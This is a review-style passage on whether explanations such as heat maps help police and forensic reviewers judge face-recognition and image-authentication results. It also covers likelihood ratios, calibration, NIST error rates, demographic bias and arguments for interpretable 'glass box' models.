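An explanation could make a reviewer more confident that a lookalike is the right person, or it could show the reviewer that a match is based on a pair of glasses. Researchers can test this by giving one group the machine's verdict alone and another group the verdict with an explanation.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many of these experiments measure whether people trust the system, which differs from whether they use it well. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, define trust as a belief that the system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the person's action in using the advice or not. It is appropriate if they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

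An explanation can improve overall accuracy while making people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a system's verdicts ("same person" or "different people") are right in a share $p$ of cases, and people accept a share $a$ of the correct verdicts and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer, so

$$
\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).
$$

In this invented example, an explanation makes people accept more verdicts of both kinds.

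| | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accuracy if the system is right 95% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 90% | 50% | 88.0% | 70.0% |
| Verdict with explanation | 95% | 70% | 91.8% | 62.5% |

The explanation lowers the chance that the reviewer will catch a wrong match to an innocent person from 50% to 30%, even though it looks like a success with the accurate system. An experiment that measures only trust, or only overall accuracy, would miss this drop.

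*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which explanations made members of the public trust police advice systems more. This finding is useful for a police force that wants people to use its online services, but it doesn't show that people became better at recognising bad advice.

### Dutch officers and escape routes

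Police officers may respond to explanations differently from the lay volunteers in most experiments. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) surveyed 124 Dutch officers online. Each officer read up to three invented crime reports (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

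The experiment used a two-by-two design, varying whether the recommendation agreed with officers' usual judgement and whether it came with an explanation. The researchers had interviewed some officers beforehand to learn what they would usually think. Officers expect people who rob cash machines to escape by highway in a fast car, so recommending the location near the highway agreed with their judgement. The explanation for this recommendation was that robbery suspects often flee that way.

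The officers completed 294 reports in total and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations significantly more when they agreed with the officers' own judgement, by 0.38 points after the researchers adjusted for repeated answers from the same person. Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, which was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so the experiment can't exclude an effect as large as that of agreement. Officers did notice the explanations, since they rated explained recommendations as more detailed.

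Trust also predicted whether officers chose the recommended location. Each additional point of trust raised the odds by just over a quarter, though this result was only barely significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already think, and that even a good explanation won't overturn their judgement. The researchers argue that officers could therefore correct a faulty system, but won't correct errors that match their own biases.

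The experiment could not test whether officers correct a faulty system, because neither location was the right answer. An officer who went against the recommendation might have been correcting a mistake or ignoring good advice.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which a simple label changed how people judged two faces. One likely reason is that the officers knew about escape routes and had their own opinions, whereas few people have a firm opinion about whether two photographs of strangers match. A detective with a candidate list may be poor at comparing the faces but already suspect someone on the list. The Dutch results suggest that the detective would trust the software more for naming that person, whether or not it gave a reason.

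### Retired officers choosing where to patrol

Mehrotra and colleagues studied 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people, measuring how much they felt they trusted an AI assistant separately from the quality of their decisions. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a crime hotspot for a police patrol. The assistant then gave its own choice, and participants made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, a written one, a visual one or a combination of the two. The explanations included the assistant's confidence, how much each factor had contributed, and a similar past case.

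On a scale from −100 to +100, officers who saw the combined explanation rated their trust at 61 on average, compared with 41 for the other officers. The 12 officers were split into four groups, so one or two people could account for this difference. The type of explanation had no significant effect on lay participants' trust, though they found the visual and combined explanations useful.

Decisions did not improve in either study. The officers chose the right hotspot in about four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in about three. No type of explanation significantly improved any measure of appropriate trust among the lay participants, and the officers' results showed no major differences. The assistant was right in four rounds, so always following its advice would have given the officers the same result and the lay participants a better one.

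The researchers decided in advance which hotspots were right, because nobody can establish the best place for a real patrol. It is unclear whether the explanations contained information that could have helped participants tell the right hotspots from the wrong ones. If they didn't, the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that contain such information.

In their comments, half of the officers wrote that they reasoned on their own first and then looked at the recommendation. Twelve lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work.

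### Heat maps for hotel rooms and ages

An experiment on hotel photographs resembles a face search more closely. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts working against human trafficking identify hotel rooms in photographs. A neural network ranks images from a large database by their similarity to the photograph, and as with faces, the top result can be a lookalike.

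The researchers recruited 54 people on a college campus and asked each to identify four hotels, two easy and two hard. Half of the participants could open a heat map for any result, showing which parts of the two rooms contributed most to the similarity. Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels and scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second, and 0 if it was missing.

On the hard searches, people with heat maps scored 0.69 on average and people without them scored 0.63. Those with heat maps rated their confidence at 3.03 out of 5, and those without rated it at 3.28. Heat maps had no significant effect on scores, confidence or the time people took. On the easy searches, nearly everyone put the right hotel first.

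The experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also excluded seven people who had the heat maps but never opened one, leaving 19 in that group and 26 in the other. People who ignore a heat map may differ from those who use it, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

Wazzan and colleagues also asked participants how they thought an image search works. Those who gave knowledgeable answers did better on the hard searches and opened the heat maps about half as often as the others. In this knowledgeable group, people with heat maps were less confident than people without them but no less accurate. Three said they used the maps to confirm what they already thought. Another opened them when unable to see why the system had ranked an image so highly, which seems a better way to find mistakes.

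A larger experiment tested whether people notice when a heat map is wrong. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some also saw a neural network's estimate, and some of these saw a heat map with it. The map came from that network, from a second network trained on misleading backgrounds, or from a program that placed random blotches near the edge of the picture. The age estimate always came from the first network.

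| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and genuine heat map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and heat map from the second network | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random heat map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from an AI "teammate" called Pat | 8.0 |

The system's age estimates made people more accurate, but adding a heat map of any kind made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how closely they followed the estimates. Giving the system a name and a picture worked as well as the genuine heat map. Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the system was bad at finding the face but followed its estimates because the ages sounded mostly right.

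Guessing an age is different from matching two faces, but the random maps suggest that an investigator might accept a heat map that has nothing to do with how the software reached its result. Wazzan and colleagues also cite work by Nguyen in which heat maps made people worse at fine-grained image classification, where the categories look alike, a problem similar to telling a perpetrator from a lookalike.

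### Direct tests with faces

Few researchers have tested explanations on people who are matching faces, and most of the relevant studies measured something else. In a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) examined whether people could adjust their trust to a face-matching system's actual reliability. The extra information was a dissimilarity score, the system's rating of how different two faces are. When these scores appeared next to wrong verdicts, they didn't help people calibrate their trust or affect their decisions.

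Ng also compared face-matching professionals with novices. Both groups trusted the system less on pairs where its advice was wrong, but they were also less accurate on those pairs. The lower trust suggests that they sensed a problem, though not reliably enough to avoid errors. Some of those pairs may also have been harder for people. The study is rare evidence of how professionals respond to face-recognition advice, but participants saw a score rather than reasons, so it doesn't show how professionals would respond to a heat map or a written explanation.

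A conference abstract by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues lists "explainable AI predictions" as one of three factors they tested in face matching. The other two correspond to the first two experiments in their 2026 paper, so the "explanation" was probably the similarity rating from the third experiment.

Some developers have used people to evaluate their explanations. *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023) describes a network that compares faces patch by patch, and reports "promising explainability" from a human study of its visualisations. This is the developers' judgement of their own system, and it doesn't establish whether anyone made better decisions. *Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability* describes how to collect people's preferences between heat maps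 from two tools, including heat maps of false matches. People could prefer the clearer map of a false match and still accept the match.

*Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) proposes a more useful arrangement, in which people use heat maps to judge only the pairs that a confidence score marks as doubtful. The researchers left this for future work. They acknowledge that their maps show only local similarities and can't show a similar skin colour or face shape.

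Estrada-Real and colleagues argue that a model's written justification can help an operator by showing the visual cues behind a wrong decision. But they knew which matches were false when they read the justifications. An operator wouldn't know, and might see the same text as a good argument for the match.

A direct test would give reviewers some candidate lists that include the perpetrator and some that don't. It could compare a verdict alone, an explanation alone and both together, as *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) did for a different task. Researchers would have to count the true matches that reviewers reject separately from the false ones they accept. Adding random heat maps, as Chu and colleagues did, would show whether reviewers use what a map contains or are just reassured by having one.

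The experiments on other tasks can show general habits, such as using an explanation to confirm an existing opinion, but not how often a heat map would lead a reviewer to accept a lookalike. Two similar hotel rooms usually have a lamp or a headboard that differs, but a blurred probe may not show any feature that separates two similar faces.

### Where explanations helped

The best evidence for explanations comes from visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports two preregistered experiments in which experts from different fields did inspection tasks taken from real work. Experts who received heat maps with the predictions made better decisions than those who received the predictions alone. The researchers argue that experts find it hard to compare unexplained predictions with their own knowledge, so they struggle to tell which to accept and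 which to overrule.

Face matching has room for the same kind of improvement. The commentary *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research* discusses work by Mueller and colleagues in which people regularly overruled a face-recognition system they knew was highly accurate. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, most of the errors people made with a system's help came from rejecting its correct verdicts. Explanations would be valuable if they persuaded people to keep more of the correct verdicts without accepting more of the wrong ones.

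Explanations also helped in *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), in which people played two navigation games while a system offered hints based on their facial expressions. Those who received explanations did better at the games, understood the system better and trusted it more. The researchers think the explanations gave players more control over the system. Players can also learn from what happens after a hint, which detectives often can't do after a face match.

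These results may differ largely because some explanations give users a reason they can check and others don't. In one of Wazzan and colleagues' examples, the heat map marks the decorative scarves on two hotel beds as similar. A user who looks more closely can see that the stripes differ and reject the match. A heat map of two people who look alike may offer no such clue, because the marked regions really are similar. Maps that highlight glasses or a cap are easier to act on, but how much they would improve police searches depends on how often those items cause false matches.

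Expertise probably matters too. The inspection experiments used experts, while Chu and colleagues recruited ordinary internet users. A heat map could prompt a face examiner to look more closely at a region of the original photograph. But the Dutch officers were also experienced in their task, and explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

An explanation may also need to tell users something new. The Dutch officers already knew that robbers often escape by highway, so hearing this from a computer gave them little reason to reconsider. One retired officer in Mehrotra and colleagues' study, however, valued learning about a military unit in the area, because a patrol there would require cooperation. A reviewer already looking at two faces learns little from a heat map that marks the eyes and nose.

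### Following, rejecting or cross-checking advice

Bruijnes and colleagues reach a similarly modest conclusion about police work in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter based partly on research with the Dutch police. They treat an explanation as one of several influences on whether an officer relies on AI appropriately, along with the person, the task and the organisation. They propose a model of these influences, which could help a police force decide where explanations are worth adding.

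In their view, an explanation ideally helps an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. Most of the face-matching experiments offered only the first two options, because participants had to answer from the photographs in front of them. A detective can usually cross-check, and an explanation may be more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding whether the match is right.

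For example, if a heat map shows that glasses contributed most to a score, the detective could look for a photograph of the candidate without glasses and ask an examiner to compare it with the probe image.

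## Error rates and likelihood ratios as an alternative to explanation

A detective with a heat map explaining a face-recognition match still doesn't know how often similar matches are right. Some forensic scientists think this matters more than an explanation, and that measured performance can justify relying on a method even if nobody can explain how it works.

Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, defend this view in *From understanding to justifying*. They point out that most people who take an umbrella because of a weather forecast don't know how meteorologists process their data, but have good reason to think the process works. Computational reliabilism applies the same idea to software. It holds that people are justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it.

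High accuracy in a test is only part of the evidence for reliability. Durán and colleagues also ask whether there is a scientific reason to think the task is possible, and whether other experts have scrutinised the method. Their example is a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang claimed to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 90% accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from the police and the others from the web, so the software may have learned to tell the two sources apart. An explanation that highlighted the noses and eyes the software used would not have supported the claim, because it would not supply a sound theory connecting those features to crime.

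Faces identify people, so Durán and colleagues conclude that experts can justifiably rely on automated face comparison. They mean an expert who has tested the software on images like those in the case and who reports a likelihood ratio. An officer with a ranked list of candidates usually has neither such test results nor a likelihood ratio.

*Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes a shift in forensic practice away from conclusions such as "it is a match" and towards likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the international standard ISO 21043 recommend. Many of the fingerprint examiners surveyed in 2018 opposed such a change.

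### From a similarity score to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same finding is under two hypotheses. For a similarity score $s$,

$$
LR=\frac{p(s\mid H_{\text{same}})}{p(s\mid H_{\text{diff}})},
$$

where $H_{\text{same}}$ means that both images show one person and $H_{\text{diff}}$ means that they show two different people from the relevant population. A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show one person. A ratio below 1 favours two different people.

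Face examiners already express their findings as a strength of evidence for one of two competing propositions, as *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes. They usually judge that strength themselves and state it in words. Software can score thousands of pairs of faces whose identities are known, so an expert can calculate the likelihood ratio from data.

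Suppose the software gives the two images a score of 0.57. The expert collects 1,000 pairs that show the same person and 100,000 pairs that show different people, all taken under conditions like those in the case, then runs the same software on every pair and counts how many score between 0.55 and 0.60. The table shows the results for a clear probe and a blurred one.

| Images | Same-person pairs in this range | Different-person pairs in this range | Likelihood ratio |
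|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 20 of 100,000 (0.02%) | 1,000 |
| Blurred | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 400 of 100,000 (0.4%) | 20 |

The score is the same in both rows, but it is 50 times weaker as evidence when the probe is blurred. In practice, experts fit smooth curves to the two sets of scores instead of counting within a range. They then read the height of each curve at the case's score and divide the same-person height by the different-person height.

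This also solves the problem of vendors' incompatible scales, because a likelihood ratio means the same thing whichever product it comes from.

Choosing the pairs is the difficult step. The expert must decide which conditions matter, such as lighting, pose and resolution, and find enough images that share them. Automated quality estimates can help, but the selection still requires some judgement. Durán and colleagues, writing about voice recordings, say that overlooking a relevant condition can make the ratio too high or too low. The expert could not detect this mistake from the ratio alone.

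### Checking that the ratios have the right size

Likelihood ratios are calibrated if, for example, a ratio of 1,000 occurs 1,000 times as often among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. To check this, the expert needs pairs with known identities that were not used to calculate the ratios.

The usual summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, $C_{llr}$. With $N_s$ same-person pairs and $N_d$ different-person pairs,

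$$
C_{llr}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{LR_i}\right)+\frac1{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2(1+LR_j)\right].
$$

A lower score is better. A method that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and therefore no information, scores exactly 1. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A ratio of 1,000 adds only 0.0014 to the sum if the two images show the same person, but almost 10 if they show different people.

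*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites studies that reduced the cost from about 1 to 0.15 for measurements on glass fragments, and from 0.189 to 0.163 for comparisons of speakers' voices. Neither result concerns faces, though the voice comparison used embeddings from a neural network, as face recognition does.

Software can discriminate well, meaning that it gives same-person pairs higher likelihood ratios than different-person pairs, and still be poorly calibrated. If it multiplied well-calibrated ratios by 100, it would discriminate just as well because it would rank the pairs in the same order, but it would overstate the evidence a hundredfold. A vendor's accuracy figure can therefore be excellent even if the ratios reported for individual matches are badly exaggerated.

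Some systems report a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. *FairCal* (2021) calls such a system calibrated if, for example, 90% of the pairs to which it gives a 90% probability of a match are matches. The software learns to convert cosine similarity into a probability from pairs with known answers, so the probability it reports depends on what share of those pairs match. If half of them do, a probability of 99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. For one person in a gallery of ten million, that ratio would give a probability of about 0.001%.

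### The odds in a search of ten million people

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the candidate is the perpetrator. To get from one to the other, we also need the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone compared the faces. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, combines them:

$$
\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times LR .
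$$

In the invented search of ten million people from the first section, assume that the perpetrator is in the gallery and that everyone in it is equally likely to be the perpetrator beforehand. The prior odds for any one person are then about 1 to 10 million. If the comparison yields a likelihood ratio of one million,

$$
\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\times 1{,}000{,}000=\frac{1}{10},
$$

so the odds are 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. This agrees with the earlier count, in which a false match rate of one in a million produced about ten innocent candidates alongside the perpetrator.

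People can easily mistake "a million times more probable if this is the man" for "a million to one that this is the man". Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and here it would make a 9% probability look like near certainty.

Both assumptions affect the answer. If there is only a 50% chance that the perpetrator is in the gallery, the probability falls to about 5%. It rises if other evidence already made this candidate more likely than the others. Suppose phone records show that the perpetrator is one of 50,000 people, including the candidate. The same likelihood ratio then gives odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

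This is a precise reason to treat a match as a lead. The match is valuable, but it needs other evidence that is independent of the face. A witness who says the candidate looks like the perpetrator may just be noticing the resemblance the software already found.

### NIST's results for searches and for demographic groups

The false match rate in the invented search is much higher than the best software achieves with good photographs. NIST measures one-to-many searches with two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone anyway.

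ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) gave a false negative rate of 0.15% for NEC's software at a false positive rate of 0.001, or one search in a thousand. If those rates held for a gallery of ten million, the false match rate for a single comparison would be roughly one in ten billion. A match above the threshold would then have a likelihood ratio of about ten billion, and the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the candidate being the perpetrator, provided that the perpetrator was in the gallery. Under these conditions, a match would be very strong evidence even without an explanation.

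More recent results appear even better. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios, including a search of 12 million people's mugshots. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. These are a vendor's statements about its own product, though they refer to an independent test.

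The company also claimed to rank in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Differences between demographic groups have been a serious problem with other software. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, cite a 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which found that they misidentified Black faces more often than white ones, up to 100 times as often. A top ranking is encouraging, but an investigator still needs the error rates for the candidate's demographic group.

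Such differences change the strength of the evidence. In the example from Grother in the first section, the nominal false match rate was about one in 33,000, but the real rate for young men born in Ghana was about one in 1,550. If the software accepts nearly every true match, these rates correspond to likelihood ratios of about 33,000 and 1,550. Giving a court the nominal figure in a case about two such men would overstate the evidence more than twentyfold. The comparison pairs should therefore resemble the person in the probe image in sex, age and ethnicity, as far as the image shows them.

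Testers can find these differences without knowing their cause. *Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) looked for one cause in the frequencies of an image, which are the fine and coarse patterns of brightness that make it up. The researchers removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from pairs of face images and measured how much the similarity score changed. Their 24,000 test pairs came in equal numbers from four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.

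Different frequencies mattered for different groups, and the differences grew when the researchers deliberately biased a network by leaving one group out of its training. People cannot see many of these patterns, so neither a heat map over the nose nor a list of facial features would reveal them. Explanations based on frequencies could help a developer repair a network, though networks may behave unusually on images with missing frequencies because they never trained on such images.

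### Why a benchmark figure may not fit a blurred probe

NIST notes that the low error rates in its tests come mostly from "excellent cooperative live-capture mugshot images" taken with an attendant present. The main dataset in its 2018 test had 26.6 million reasonably well controlled photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). Street cameras, by contrast, record people who are not posing, in uncontrolled light.

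Blur lowers the scores of true matches, so the software misses more perpetrators, and it can raise the scores of some false matches, as with the 32-by-24-pixel face in Grother's slides. The invented table above shows both effects, either of which can weaken a match. A likelihood ratio from mugshots would be wrong for the blurred probe even if the software worked as it did in the benchmark.

NIST's benchmarks also don't test a police department's gallery, its settings or the person who reviews the candidates, and Grother states in his slides that the results are not a certification. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FBI had made only limited assessments of its system's accuracy before deploying it, and had not assessed the systems run by its external partners. Garrett and Rudin compare this with paying informants without checking whether they are reliable.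 Their comparison is a good argument for validation, even when the police treat a match only as a lead.

Tests on surveillance imagery exist, but they are much smaller. The commercial system in the study by Sony and colleagues made no false matches on 5,000 pairs of different people. This is impressive for one-to-one comparison, but by the usual 95% bound, the system's actual false match rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, a search of ten million people would return about 6,000 false matches.

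The size of the test also limits likelihood ratios. A test with 5,000 different-person pairs cannot support a ratio of one million, because it is far too small to show how rarely different people produce such a high similarity score. An expert who reports a huge ratio from a small dataset is relying on the shape of a fitted curve in a region with almost no data. The problem is worse if the same few people appear in many of the pairs, because those pairs contain less information than the same number of independent pairs.

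### Tools that say what is wrong with an image

Users of the software need to know whether a particular probe falls within the conditions of the test. Image-quality tools address this directly, but most give only a single score for how useful an image is for face recognition. A low score can indicate a problem without identifying it.

*Multi-Task Explainable Quality Networks for Large-Scale Forensic Facial Recognition* (Macarulla Rodríguez, Unzueta Irurtia and colleagues, 2023) presents XQNets, networks that report a quality value for a face image and the attributes of the face and its surroundings associated with that value. During training, the network learns how much each attribute contributes to the value. The researchers tested XQNets on LFW, a public set of photographs, and SCface, a set of surveillance images, and report better results than earlier methods. The networks are also fast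 enough for large collections of footage.

An examiner who knows the defect can decide what to do next. If the tool flags pose, the examiner could look for a photograph of the candidate from a similar angle and build the likelihood ratio from pairs with the same difference in pose. If it flags resolution, another frame may be better. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* notes that video offers several views of the same person but also many frames that are useless because of motion blur or because something covers the face. Measuring quality first lets an examiner discard those frames.

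Image quality also predicts whether human examiners succeed. *Prioritising quality* reports on a scoring system for sorting images before morphological analysis. The system predicted which images would lead to correct matches with 85.9% accuracy, and 95.8% of the images it rated suitable led to a correct match. It also rejected about one in six of the images that would have led to a correct match, so a strict rule against poor images would deprive some investigations of a useful result.

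These tools come closer than a heat map does to meeting Phillips and Przybocki's principle of Knowledge Limits, because they can flag a probe that is unlike the images on which the software did well. They do not protect against a good photograph of a lookalike, and the tests of XQNets do not show that examiners or detectives make better decisions when they see the warnings.

### The case for a "glass box"

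Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, argue that good test results cannot make up for a model nobody understands. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already argued for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, apply this argument to criminal cases and would put a substantial burden on the government to justify any black box.

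They call a model interpretable, or a "glass box", if people can trace its decisions step by step. Publishing the formula is not enough if it is too complicated to understand. They also consider post-hoc explanations, which describe a black box's decisions after the fact, misleading in criminal justice. They argue that such explanations are often wrong, especially for borderline decisions, where users need them most. An explanation can also give the black box more authority than it deserves.

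Their main argument is that only a glass box lets the defence find an error in an individual case. A pretrial checklist from New Mexico, for example, predicts new criminal activity on a scale of up to 13 points, with 2 points for being 22 or younger and 3 for having had a pending charge at the time of the offence. If the court's records wrongly list a pending charge, the defendant can see the 3 points and dispute them. With a black box, the same clerical error could raise the score without anyone noticing. Criminal records contain many such errors, so this is a serious advantage of the glass box.

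The second part of the argument is that transparent models need not be less accurate. Garrett and Rudin argue that for data in tables, such as ages and numbers of convictions, simple models predict about as well as complex ones. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, as reoffending does, many different models perform almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This contradicts the assumption of many legal scholars and technologists that transparency must reduce accuracy. Swofford and Champod also write that the benefits of algorithms often come with a loss of transparency.

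Babic and Cohen (2023) agree that post-hoc explanations often have little value, and call the methods behind them "insincere-by-design". But they think interpretable models involve real trade-offs in performance, so a general requirement to use them could do harm in some settings.

### Whether the argument holds for faces

Garrett and Rudin's claim about accuracy is weakest for images. They accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data such as pictures and sound, but say that developers can make these networks interpretable too. They cite a 2019 study of a network that identified birds as accurately as comparable black-box networks. The network also highlighted the part of the bird it had used, such as a woodpecker's red cap, and similar parts of its training images.

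The bird network classifies images by species, using categories that birdwatchers can separate by named marks. Searching a gallery for a face is a different task because it requires distinguishing millions of people, often by differences that nobody can name. The success with birds is a reason to try the same approach with faces, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the result would be.

The patch-based face network by Ozturk and colleagues is better evidence because it was about as accurate as conventional networks at comparing pairs of faces. But it is only partly readable, so its decisions can't be traced step by step. Its tests were also far too small to measure a false match rate of one in ten billion.

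The claim is therefore unproven for face searches, though nobody has refuted it. NIST's benchmark is free and open to developers worldwide, so someone could settle much of the question by entering an interpretable network in the one-to-many test. Until one performs about as well as the leading commercial products, requiring interpretable systems might mean accepting more false matches.

The argument about finding individual errors also changes when the input is a photograph. In the New Mexico checklist, an error is a false entry that the defendant can recognise. A face search takes two images, and the defence can already look at both. If the candidate is a lookalike, there may be no faulty step for the defence to find.

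An interpretable network could still reveal that a match rests on glasses or a background, and it could expose a weakness that validation misses. Durán and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. If every test photograph of a wolf also has snow in it, the classifier passes. A face network could similarly learn to rely on clothing or lighting if each person's photographs, in both the training and test sets, were all taken on a single day. Testers who could see what the network used would know to compare photographs from different days.

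Some of Garrett and Rudin's examples are about secrecy. They describe simple mathematical errors in the FBI's DNA statistics that went undetected for more than 15 years because the figures were not public. In New York, concerns about the accuracy of software for analysing DNA mixtures came to light only after a judge ordered the release of its source code. Both cases support letting outsiders inspect forensic software, but neither shows that the model has to be simple. NIST found the demographic differences in face recognition by testing compiled software that it could not see inside.

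Relying on measured performance also requires access, because someone has to be able to check the measurements. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community, who described difficulty assessing and contesting the results of forensic software, including facial recognition. For proprietary products, Durán and colleagues suggest giving more weight to expert scrutiny, but they acknowledge that a few available indicators can then dominate the assessment and that there is no objective way to weight them.

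Some people in the legal system want both error rates and explanations. One interviewee told Swofford and Champod that the error rate was the minimum a court needed, but would still exclude a result if nobody could understand the design of the system that produced it. A validation study alone would not satisfy someone with that view.

Permission to run the software may be the most useful form of access for a defendant who says it picked a lookalike. A defence expert could give it photographs of other men, blurred to match the probe, and count how often an innocent man scores as high as the defendant did. This test would not require the expert to interpret the software's embeddings.

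## Unexplained results in authenticating images and video

A face search does not check whether the probe image is authentic. The software computes an embedding from whatever face is in the file, even if a program generated that face or the sender copied it from a stranger's profile. A defence expert who runs the software on photographs of other men therefore tests only how it compares faces.

Forensic authentication means showing that an image or video is what somebody claims it is. In *86% fake*, Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026) say an expert has to find out who created the file, when, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is what its supplier says it is. They treat detecting whether AI generated or changed the content as a separate, narrower task. A genuine, unaltered photograph can pass that narrower test and still mislead the police if it comes with a false story.

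### What a detector's percentage means

If a program invented the face in a probe image, every candidate is a real person who only resembles that face. A detector for synthetic images could flag the image before the search.

Most detectors of fake images and video are neural networks. Developers train them on genuine and generated images to tell the two apart, and many report only a percentage, such as an 86% likelihood that a video is fake. Zotovic, who works in digital forensics, and Pusey and Ramkissoon, who are at a law firm, object that such a figure usually comes without context or alternative explanations. For example, compression, later editing or unusual but natural lighting might have raised the score. They contrast this with an examiner who finds that somebody opened an illicit website straight after reading email, and who can say that the person probably clicked a link but that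 a pop-up could also have opened the page.

Like a match probability, even a well-calibrated percentage depends on the mix of images used to calibrate it. Suppose that half of those images were synthetic. A score of 86% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $0.86/0.14\approx 6.1$. If only one in 100 of the images that a police unit receives is synthetic, the odds for an image with this score are

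$$
\frac{1}{99}\times 6.1\approx 0.062,
$$

which is a probability of about 6%.

This calculation also assumes that the image resembles the ones in the test. A detector may have learned the traces of the particular generators in its training set, and a newer generator may not leave them. High accuracy on familiar generators is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Testers can check for this by leaving one generator's images out of the training set and measuring the detector on them. Developers also retrain detectors as generators change, so the same file could get a different score a year later. Zotovic and colleagues see this as a problem for reproducibility, because a second expert should be able to repeat the analysis and get the same result.

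### Verdicts and heat maps for synthetic faces

A heat map is one way to give a reason for a detector's verdict. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd and colleagues tested whether this helps. They recruited 1,560 participants online for their experiments, and 1,260 of them took part in the comparison of verdicts and heat maps.

Each participant first judged 18 faces without help. Six were real photographs and twelve were synthetic, two from each of six generators. They also had to draw on the image to mark what had led them to their answer. They then judged another 18 faces with the detector's verdict ("authentic" or "synthetic"), its heat map, or both. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

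Without help, participants correctly identified 66% of the real photographs and 52% of the synthetic faces. Their accuracy on synthetic faces varied widely by generator. They spotted 94% of the faces from ProGAN, the oldest generator, but only about 25% of those from StyleGAN2. They judged StyleGAN2's faces to be real more often than they did the real photographs.

| Help from the detector | Average accuracy |
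|---|---|
| None | About 56% |
| Heat map only | About 56% |
| Verdict and heat map | About 56% |
| Verdict only, conventionally trained detector | 59% |
| Verdict only, detector trained with human guidance | 61% |

The human-guided detector had learned to focus on regions that people had marked as important. Its heat maps looked more like the participants' own drawings, but they didn't help either.

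Participants generally agreed with the detector more often when they saw its heat map as well as its verdict, but they were less accurate than those who saw only the verdict. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the map made people more confident in a detector that was often wrong.

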